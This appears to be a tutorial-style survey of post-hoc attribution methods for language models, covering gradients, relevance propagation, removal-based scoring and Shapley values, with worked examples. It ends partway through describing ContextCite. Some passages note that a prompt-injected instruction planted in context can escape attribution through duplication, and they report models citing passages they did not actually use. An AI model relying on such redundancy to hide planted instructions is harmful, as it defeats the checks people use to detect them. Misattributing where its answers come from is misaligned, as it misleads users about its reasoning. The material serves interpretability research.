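# Post-hoc attribution for language-model outputs, and whether training can make it more accurate

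## What an attribution score says about a language model's output

Post-hoc attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a language model has written. Such a method takes a trained model, an input and the model's output, and gives each part of the input an attribution score, a number meant to express how much that part contributed to the output. "Post-hoc" means that the method analyses the model after training, without changing it. Someone who has asked a model to summarise forty pages might use the scores to find the sentence behind a surprising claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses them to check generated statements, to improve answers by cutting irrelevant sentences from a long context, and to locate text that an attacker has planted there.

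Attribution scores are easy to compute but hard to check, because the true contributions in an ordinary model are unknown. Some researchers have therefore trained a separate model to predict the effects of removing text, taught a model to report what influenced it, or trained the model being explained so that removing text from its input is a meaningful test of that text's influence. Whether these methods make attributions more accurate depends on what counts as an accurate attribution.

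### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. In the standard design, described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the model adds a second vector that marks the token's position, passes the sums through a stack of layers, and then predicts the next token.

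That prediction starts as a set of logits, one real number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same amount to all four logits would leave every probability unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

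The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and predicts again, so that each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next one. It follows that the probability of a whole response R, given a context C and a query Q, is a product over the tokens of the response:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then follows with probability 0.77, the pair has probability 0.34. These products become tiny for long responses, so researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The pair's log-probability is −0.82 plus −0.26, or −1.08. A log-probability is never above zero, and a fall of 0.69 means the probability has halved.

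Many attribution methods keep the response fixed and recompute its probability under a changed input. To explain one sentence or phrase, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the probability of only that passage's tokens, given everything the model wrote before it. In both cases the score is based on a probability, and a high probability means that the text is typical, not that it is correct. An attribution can help explain why a model was likely to write a sentence, but it does not show whether the sentence is true.

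### One number for each source

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function τ(p, X, S, Y) that takes a language model p, an input sequence X, a set S of sources, and an output sequence Y, and returns one real number per source. A source is any stretch of the input that the analyst wants to score as a unit, such as a token, sentence, paragraph, or document. The sources need not cover the whole input, so an analyst interested only in the retrieved articles can leave the question out of S.

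This definition specifies only the form of an attribution, so a function that returned random numbers would satisfy it. The same paper bases the meaning of an attribution on removal. A set of tokens influences the model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea as a subtraction. A token's score is the logit of the output with the full input, minus the logit of the same output when the token is replaced by a baseline that represents missing input.

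### Faithful or merely convincing

When a method highlights the same sentence a careful reader would have picked, that is weak evidence that the model relied on it, because the reader and the model may have reached the answer in different ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. One of their examples is a system with an extra component that is trained on human-written explanations to write its own. The component learns to produce convincing text, but nothing guarantees that the text matches the model's computation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations carry legal consequences.

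Faithfulness is the harder quality to measure, since researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly and must rely on proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and lead to conclusions that vary between tasks and models, and it calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

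Madsen and colleagues try to make the notion checkable by splitting it into two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, the measured effects of interventions such as removing a source. Validity requires the interventions to be of a kind the model was trained to handle. Without validity, good agreement may mean little. A model that never saw text with gaps during training may react to the gap itself, and a score that predicts this reaction is a poor guide to the model's ordinary behaviour. The definition has the merit that a method can fail it, but it is not a neutral standard, because it comes from Guide Labs, which builds models meant to satisfy it.

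### Supporting a statement and causing it

"Attribution" has two established meanings in this field, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls corroborative and contributive. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, as a citation does. Those sources would support the statement whichever model produced it. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused this particular model to produce the statement.

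Corroborative and contributive methods can give different results. A model may misread a fact in its context and write something false. Nothing in the context supports the false statement, so a corroborative method may find no source, while a contributive method should identify the misread fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this case when they apply the distinction to text in the input. A model may also state something it learned in training without using a document in its context that agrees, in which case the document corroborates the statement but did not contribute to it.

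*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that retrieve documents and cite them. It calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model relied on the document. Up to 57% of the citations in its experiment were unfaithful. The paper calls this pattern post-rationalization, in which the model attaches a reference that fits what it would have written anyway.

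In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models' answers depended on the retrieved passages. They took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The answer had depended on the passages if it changed to the false value, and on the model's training if it kept the original. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from training. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation, which looked right but misstated where the answer came from. An automatic check of whether passages support a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing claims that came from training from those that came from the passages. The exact rates deserve some caution because they vary with the size of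 the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, the share of claims from training was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away.

"Contribute" is still ambiguous. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries. The two readings agree if the passage is the model's only source for a fact. But if the model also learned the fact in training, deleting the text may change nothing, and it is reasonable to say either that the passage contributed nothing or that its content was what the answer needed.

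Attribution to training examples is a different task with the same name, and Worledge and colleagues reserved the term "contributive" for it. The sources are documents from the training data, and the question is whether a model trained without them would still behave the same way. Deleting a sentence from a prompt requires only one more run of the model, but deleting a training document requires training a new model, which is prohibitively expensive for large models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, therefore checked such methods on models that they had fine-tuned on invented facts, so that the documents stating each fact were its only possible source. Some systems instead retrieve the training documents that most resemble an output in the model's internal representation. This resemblance is not evidence that the documents caused the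 output, and Madsen and colleagues, who offer such a retrieval feature, do not claim that it is.

### Five choices behind every score

Even after settling on contributive attribution to the input, an analyst has decisions left to make. A classifier has one input and one output. A language model makes a prediction at every token, and its own earlier tokens are among the inputs. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things:

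- the score explained, meaning the number whose rise or fall the attribution accounts for, such as a logit, a probability or a log-probability;
- what is held fixed, meaning whatever stays in the computation at its actual value while the method neither varies it nor gives it a score;
- the output, which may be one token, a phrase or a whole response;
- the generation process, which may run from left to right or, in a diffusion model, start from masked positions and fill them in over several passes;
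- the eligible features, meaning the parts of the input that can receive a score.

In Nguyen's example, a model is prompted to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir." An analyst can ask at least three questions about that output using the same model and method.

| Setting | Output | Score explained | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | prompt and "Le chien est" |
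| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | summed log-probability of the four words | the generated sentence | prompt |

In the local setting, the scores concentrate on "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. When the analyst holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt, "black" gets the largest score. Both results are valid answers to different questions. Concluding from the first that the English sentence hardly mattered would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

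Two attribution tools can disagree without either being wrong, because they may be explaining different things. ContextCite scores parts of the context by their effect on the probability of the response. The software toolkits Inseq and Captum typically explain a single next token, and can also score the text generated before it.

The choice of score can change how prompt tokens rank. It seems the least consequential of the five choices because logit, log-probability and probability all describe how strongly the model favours the same token. Nguyen tested it on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 questions from the Natural Questions Open dataset and answers of at most 16 tokens. The attribution method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. Only the score varied. Spearman rank correlation, which is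 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The five highest-scoring prompt tokens overlapped by 43% to 60%.

A little algebra explains how this can happen. Write ℓ(y) for the logit of token y. Then

log p(y) = ℓ(y) − log Σ exp ℓ(v), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

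Unlike the logit, the log-probability therefore depends on the competing tokens. Suppose deleting a sentence lowers all four logits in Jurafsky and Martin's example by 1. The sentence's attribution score is 1 if we measure the drop in the logit of "all", but 0 if we measure the drop in its probability, which is still 0.44.

Integrated Gradients can rank input tokens differently depending on whether it explains an output token's probability, p(y), or its log-probability, even though the two always rise and fall together. The gradient of p(y), its rate of change as each embedding shifts slightly, equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), so at any single input both gradients rank the tokens in the same order. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at many points between the blank input and the real one, and p(y) varies along the way. Explaining the probability therefore gives more weight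 to points where y is already likely.

Nguyen's experiment measured the size of the effect for only one method, one model and short factual answers. The model, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, and switching between its internal sub-networks also disturbs Integrated Gradients. The algebra, however, holds for any model that ends in a softmax.

### Two sentences that give the same answer

Stating all five choices does not always determine what the scores should be. In an invented example, a user asks what year a bridge opened and supplies three sentences. Sentence A reads "The bridge opened in 1932." Sentence B reads "Traffic first crossed the bridge on its opening day in 1932." Sentence C reads "The bridge is painted grey." The model answers "1932".

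Let A, B and C each equal 1 when the sentence is present and 0 when it is absent. Let f be the answer's score, here the amount by which its log-probability exceeds the level it has with none of the three sentences, and suppose that

f = 4 × min(A + B, 1)

Either of the first two sentences raises the log-probability by 4, which makes the answer about 55 times as probable. Once one of them is there, the other adds nothing. The eight possible subsets give these values:

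| Sentences present | A | B | C | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

This example fully specifies the model's behaviour and the five choices: the score is f, the question and the answer stay fixed, the output is "1932", generation runs from left to right, and the three sentences are eligible. Corroborative attribution is easy because A and B state the answer and C does not. What would a correct contributive attribution be?

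Sentence C should presumably get a score of zero, because adding it never changes f. A and B are interchangeable, so they should get the same score, but the table does not determine what that score is. It could measure what a sentence achieves alone, what the answer would lose without it, or its share of the joint effect, and these quantities differ when two sentences duplicate each other. The scores also cannot add up to f for every subset. To match f for A alone and for B alone, each sentence would need a score of 4, and the pair would then total 8, but the model gives 4.

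## Attribution from gradients

The simplest gradient methods score every input token after one run of the model and one pass backward through the same computation. The backward pass, which training uses to work out how to adjust a model's weights, here gives the slope of the explained score with respect to each token. The number of passes does not grow with the length of the prompt, so these methods need little compute. But a slope describes the effect of very small changes to the input, while someone who asks whether sentence A mattered is asking about a large change.

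### The slope at the full input

Here f is the score being explained and xᵢ is the embedding of token i. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is a vector with one entry for each number in the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which f changes as that number changes and everything else stays fixed. A saliency map, the most basic gradient-based attribution, uses the magnitude of this vector as the token's attribution score.

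Input times gradient uses the slope to predict the effect of a removal. If token i's embedding moves by a small amount δ, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Moving the embedding all the way to zero means setting δ = −xᵢ, so the predicted fall in f is

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is the token's score. The prediction would be exact if f were linear in the embeddings, but language models are not, and the error can be large.

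The bridge example has gradients only if A, B and C can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, with f = 4 × min(A + B, 1) as before. At the full input, A + B is 2, so a small change to either variable leaves the minimum at 1. Every slope is therefore zero, and the gradient and input times gradient both give 0, 0, 0. These scores correctly predict that deleting A alone or B alone leaves f unchanged, but they don't show that deleting both lowers f by 4.

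Researchers call this levelling-off saturation, and it can occur without duplicate sentences. Suppose an answer depends on a single sentence and has probability 1/(1 + exp(5 − 10A)), where A is 1 with the sentence and 0 without it. Removing the sentence lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.007. The slope at A = 1 is only 0.07, so input times gradient predicts a fall of 0.07 when the real fall is 0.99. Confident language models behave similarly. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) attribute logits rather than probabilities, partly because the gradient through the final softmax vanishes when the model is nearly certain of its next token.

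Madsen and colleagues conclude from this mismatch that, in general, a gradient can approximate the effect of removing a token if the model is roughly linear over the whole distance between the input with the token and the input without it, but that ordinary training does not reward this linearity. A user who receives a finished model may have no way to check whether it is linear enough.

### Adding up slopes along a path

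Integrated Gradients avoids relying on the slope at a single saturated point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x and averaging the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a fixed number of points. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, says this usually takes 50 to 300 forward passes.

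The scores satisfy an identity known as completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

At each small step along the path, f changes by the sum, over all tokens, of slope times movement. Adding these terms over the whole path gives the total change in f. Adding them separately for each token gives the scores, so the scores sum to the total change.

Sundararajan and colleagues also designed the method to satisfy two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks that compute the same function.

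In the bridge example, with a baseline of no sentences, all three variables equal α at point α on the path, so A + B is 2α. The function f rises until α reaches one half and is flat after that. Its slope with respect to A is 4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, which averages to 2. The same holds for B, and the slope with respect to C is always 0. The scores for A, B and C are therefore 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 4, the total increase in f.

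If the baseline already contains B, only A and C change along the path. A + B is always at least 1, so the slope with respect to A is zero throughout. B does not change, so its factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. The scores are 0, 0, 0, and they again add up correctly, because f is 4 at both the baseline and the input.

Satisfying completeness therefore does not show that a baseline is right, or even that the credit went to the right sentence. With the empty baseline, scores of 0, 0, 4 would also satisfy it.

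A baseline containing B is sensible for an analyst who wants to know what A adds once B is there. Nguyen holds a model's earlier words fixed in the same way, by setting the baseline at those positions to the real embeddings, so those words score exactly zero. But any token whose embedding happens to match the baseline also scores zero, however much it influences the output. Bau Lab lists five candidate baselines for language models: zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text. Each represents absence differently, and the choice can change the scores greatly.

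The attributions depend on the path from the baseline as well as on the baseline itself. A vector halfway between zero and the embedding of "1932" generally isn't the embedding of any token. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at many such points, and training doesn't ensure that the model behaves sensibly there. Different paths can also split the credit between duplicate sentences A and B differently while still satisfying completeness. If the path adds all of A before B, A gets 4 and B gets 0. Adding B first gives A 0 and B 4, and a straight path gives each sentence 2.

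Several variants replace the straight line. One, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, follows a curve that stays closer to real word embeddings. Bau Lab reports that it does better than the standard method on sentiment analysis and question answering. Staying near real words should make the individual slopes more trustworthy, but it doesn't determine how the 4 should be divided between A and B.

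### Experts that switch along the path

Completeness also requires f to change smoothly along the path, which it does not do in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router scores sub-networks called experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. As the input moves away from the baseline, the router sometimes swaps one expert for another, and f jumps. The slopes on either side do not include the jump, so their sum misses that part of the change in f.

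Nguyen measured the shortfall on OLMoE with 60 questions, using the completeness residual, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in f, as a percentage of that change. The residual can exceed 100% when the approximation overshoots. In one condition, the router selected experts again at every point on the path. In the other, the program reused the experts the router had selected for the real input, so only the weights on those experts could vary.

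With fresh choices, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. An ordinary rounding error would shrink with finer steps, but this residual did not shrink reliably. With the choice frozen, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200, and was lower than with fresh choices on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. A bug is unlikely to explain this, because the same code recovered the exact scores on a linear model to within one part in 100,000. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, showed the same pattern.

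Freezing the router's choice of experts lowers the residual, but the scores then leave out any influence a sentence had by changing that choice. The lower residual does not reflect this omission.

Nguyen also gives evidence against discarding the scores from the unfrozen model. Deleting tokens in the order of their scores did more damage than deleting them in random order for 91% of the output tokens tested. When tokens were added back instead, score order beat random order for 78%. The size of the residual correlated at most weakly with these results, with rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. This is plausible because deletion tests the order of the scores, while completeness tests their sum. Doubling every score, for example, would break completeness without changing the order. However, random order is a weak baseline, and beating it does not show that the sizes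 of the scores are meaningful.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the single backward pass but changes the rules for passing scores back. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle behind these rules as conservation, meaning that the contributions of the units in every layer add up to the logit being explained.

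Applying this to the transformer, the standard design for language models, requires a rule for attention. In an attention layer, each position computes a weighted average of "value" vectors from the positions it can draw on. The weights come from comparing the position's "query" vector with the "key" vector of each of those positions and passing the results through a softmax. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived a rule for each of these operations, and their method applies the rules backward from the layer's output.

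1. The output starts with relevance equal to its logit.
2. In a linear layer, unit j has the value zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, and input i receives Rᵢ = Σⱼ (Wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) Rⱼ. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. The constant bⱼ keeps its own share.
3. An activation function has one input and one output, so all its relevance passes through. Normalisation layers also pass relevance back unchanged.
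4. In the weighted average, each term is an attention weight times a value. Half the term's relevance goes to the weight and half to the value.
5. At the softmax, input i receives zᵢ(Rᵢ − aᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where zᵢ is that input, aᵢ is the resulting attention weight and the R's are the relevances of the weights. Softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, and the rule lets this constant part absorb some of the relevance.
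6. The product of query and key divides its relevance equally between the two.
7. At the embeddings, each token's score is the sum over the entries of its vector.

The activation rule handles saturation in the bridge example. Suppose a network computes A + B, applies the minimum as an activation function, and multiplies by 4. The output's relevance of 4 passes through the minimum unchanged and is split between A and B in proportion to their contributions. The scores are 2, 2, 0, and computing them requires no baseline or path. Where a gradient would multiply by the slope of the minimum, which is zero here, the activation rule in effect multiplies by the ratio of the minimum's output to its input, which is one half.

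Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on LLaMA 2-7B, an open language model, as it predicted the next word of Wikipedia text. They measured how much more the model's output degraded when they replaced the highest-scoring tokens first rather than the lowest-scoring. AttnLRP reached 10.93 on this measure, Integrated Gradients 4.05, input times gradient 0.18 and random scores −0.07.

The weakness of relevance propagation is that its scores depend on how a network carries out a computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the equal-split rule gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The product is 24 either way, and setting any one input to zero makes it zero.

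The bridge example has the same problem. The expression 4A + 4B − 4AB matches every row of the table of subsets, and the rules give A and B 2 each. The same function can be written as 4A + 4(1 − A)B, but then the rules give A 4 and B 0.

You et al. also compared attributions with the effect of hiding one token at a time from BERT, a small text classifier from 2018. On short film-review sentences, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with those effects. An older variant, which treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values, had a correlation of 0.52. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.05, even though it satisfies implementation invariance. On longer reviews, the two relevance methods had correlations of 0.25 and 0.26. You et al. blame the softmax rule for much of AttnLRP's error, and the gains from skipping it were largest in the middle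 and later layers.

These results come from one small model that does not generate text, so they are weak evidence of how AttnLRP ranks on current language models. Single removals are also an imperfect reference because they would give both A and B a score of zero. The arithmetic about the order of multiplication holds for any model.

Relevance rules can also leave out parts of a transformer. Early versions did not pass relevance through the feed-forward layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions omit the encoding of token positions, which violates conservation of relevance and misses the part of a prediction that depends on word order.

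### Newer methods for text generators

Two methods from 2026 adapt these ideas to decoder-only models, the kind that generate text from left to right. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026) propose in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, stops the gradient at the attention layers instead of following it down to the embeddings. At the position about to produce the next token, an attention layer's output is o = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ, where λᵢ is the weight on position i and vᵢ is its value vector. Let w be the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to o. The score of token i in that layer is

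Hᵢ = max(0, w · λᵢvᵢ)

and the method combines these scores over several layers and repeats the calculation for each generated token. It also replaces the softmax weights with rescaled query–key similarities, because softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on a few tokens.

The formula discards evidence against the output because it takes the maximum with zero. Its score for position i also reflects only partly the input token at that position, because by the upper layers the vector there contains information from other tokens.

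Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When they removed important tokens, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but on one of them it only narrowly beat the next-best method, 0.520 to 0.517, and random scores reached 0.499. When they kept important tokens and removed the rest, no method clearly won. Most methods beat random scores only at settings that retained more than half the input.

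Layer-wise Target Propagation starts from the output token's unembedding vector, whose dot product with the model's final internal state is the token's logit. Jantsch and colleagues carry this vector backward through the layers, holding all activations at their values from the original run, to get a vector tᵢ at each input position. The score for the input token at position i is xᵢ · tᵢ, which has the form of input times gradient with tᵢ in place of the gradient.

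The method differs in how it computes tᵢ. Attention weights and the gates in feed-forward layers control how much content gets through, and the method sends half of the vector back through these controls and half through the content. At a gate, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope, similar to relevance propagation. For the softmax, it uses AttnLRP's rule, which breaks completeness. Its residual is 0.73 on a normalised measure where zero means that the scores add up to the logit, compared with 1.01 for input times gradient and 6.59 for the plain gradient.

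Jantsch and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens, and then by zeroing all the others. The figures below give the difference in the correct token's probability between the two conditions, summarised over different numbers of tokens (higher is better).

| Method | Factual completion (Known 1000) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2.0) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
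|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Plain gradients perform close to random on all three datasets. The new method performs best on all three, but on reading comprehension it barely beats averaging the attention weights. Its clearest advantage is on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. According to the paper, the method's linear approximations may fail when a prediction depends on strong interactions between parts of the model.

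### A quantity added to every logit

AttnLRP, Grad-ELLM and Layer-wise Target Propagation all explain logits, so they are open to an objection from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever g is. But it also adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient.

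In the bridge example, let the logit of "1932" follow f, and let g be 10 × C. Every logit in the vocabulary rises by 10 when the sentence about grey paint is present. The model writes the same text with the same probabilities, but Integrated Gradients on the logit gives attributions of 2, 2 and 10. Removing C and measuring the fall in the logit would also give 10, so the error comes from the choice of score and not only from the use of gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made this kind of change to VGG19, an image classifier, so that its logits depended heavily on one corner of an internal layer while its probabilities stayed the same.

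The objection matters even when nobody has tampered with the model, because ordinary training does not fix g. Srinivas and Fleuret found it puzzling that logit gradients nevertheless tend to highlight sensible parts of an image. They hypothesize that the logits also encode, as a by-product, which inputs are typical of each class. In experiments on small images, gradients became more structured when training improved this implicit model of the data and less structured when training worsened it. If they are right, a convincing gradient map may reflect what the network learned about typical inputs rather than how it chose between answers.

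Explaining the log-probability removes g, because a shift shared by every logit cancels out. Subtracting the logit of a competing token also removes g, and explains why the model wrote one token rather than the other. However, the gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the model becomes certain, so switching from logits to log-probabilities to remove the shift may introduce saturation.

### Attributions for a network with random weights

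In 2018 Julius Adebayo and several colleagues proposed a minimum test for attribution methods. It compares a trained network's attributions with those computed after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, often starting from the top layers. If the two sets of attributions look alike, the method is responding to the input or the architecture, not to anything the network learned. A companion test compares attributions from a normally trained network with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

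Plain gradients passed a test that compares a method's pictures for trained and random networks. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative signals on the backward pass, failed because its pictures looked much the same for both. The result was influential because those pictures had seemed convincing.

Later critics questioned how to interpret a pass or a failure. A method that returned fresh random numbers would pass easily, so the test can favour noisy methods over precise ones. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers' activations unchanged, so scores that depend on those activations may be right to stay similar. Methods that multiply by the input, such as input times gradient, also keep a trace of the input in their scores whatever the weights are. The original results came largely from images. Later experiments found that randomising the weights changes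 gradient attributions more for text classifiers than for image classifiers, so a method's result on images is a poor guide to its result on language.

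## Attribution by removing parts of the input

Removal-based methods delete a sentence from the input, run the model again and measure the change in the original response's probability. A gradient can also be used to estimate this change, but only by assuming that the model is linear. Removal-based methods require many extra runs of the model, and their scores are hard to interpret when one sentence's effect depends on which others are present.

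### Removing one source at a time

Leave-one-out is the simplest of these methods. Its score for source sᵢ is the fall in the log-probability of the response R when that source alone is missing from the context C:

LOOᵢ = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

For n sources this takes n + 1 runs, one with the full context and one per source.

In the bridge example, f stays at 4 when any single sentence is removed, so leave-one-out gives scores of 0, 0, 0. A user could wrongly conclude from these zeros, as from the gradient's, that the model ignored its context.

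*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with security consequences. A user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One text in the context gives the date, and another, planted by an attacker, contains an instruction to output the same date. Deleting either text changes little because the other remains, so the planted instruction gets a low score.

Parts of an input often overlap in content. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that the same fact often appears in several places in a long visual document, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for one query tend to share content. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that methods that score each unit's marginal effect failed in controlled tests where redundant text was added to prompts.

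An analyst can also run the model with each source alone, which gives 4, 4, 0 in the bridge example. But single-source runs fail when an answer needs two sources. Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that contains "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", from which a model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither sentence alone makes that answer likely. Leave-one-out works well here because deleting either sentence breaks the inference.

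### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average a source's effect over every combination of the other sources. Write f(T) for the score when only the sources in T are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) ]

where the sum runs over every subset T of the other sources. The second bracket is what source i adds to T. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of T come before i. For sentence A in the bridge example, the terms are:

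| Sentences already present | Weight | What A adds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 4 |
| C | 1/6 | 4 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 2. B also gets 2 and C gets 0, the same split that Integrated Gradients produced with an empty baseline.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses this rule to divide revenue among the documents behind a summary. The scores add up to the total, documents that contribute equally get equal scores, and a document that never adds anything gets zero. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these three properties and a fourth, additivity, so anyone who accepts all four as axioms must use it to split the 4 between A and B.

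The axioms suit dividing a payment, where the shares must add up to the total, but they are less obviously right for finding planted text. If an attacker inserts ten copies of an instruction and any one of them is enough to produce the output, each copy gets a tenth of the credit and looks harmless.

Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset, which means 8 runs for three sentences and about a trillion for forty. In practice, a program shuffles the sources, adds them one at a time, records each change in f, and averages over several shuffles. Each shuffle takes about n runs for n sources, and a few shuffles give noisy scores. For example, if five copies of a sentence are each sufficient, a copy gets credit only when it comes before the other four, so with five shuffles it has a 33% chance of scoring zero.

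Wang and colleagues respond by averaging only the largest changes, for example the top 20%. Over many shuffles of the bridge example, A and B would each score 4. Duplication no longer lowers the scores, but they don't add up to the total.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

A surrogate model is a simple function that predicts the output's probability from which sources are present. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, fits one to a classifier's outputs on altered versions of an input. ContextCite applies the idea to text generation, in these steps:

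1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Draw a random subset by keeping each sentence with probability one half, and repeat this 32 to 256 times.
3. For each subset, delete the other sentences and compute p, the probability of the original response or of a chosen passage within it.
4. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while this quantity can take any value, which suits a linear fit. Statisticians call it the logit of p, but it is not the raw score that a language model gives each token.
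5. Fit a constant plus one weight for each sentence that is present. The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sizes of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero.
6. Read the weights as attribution scores.

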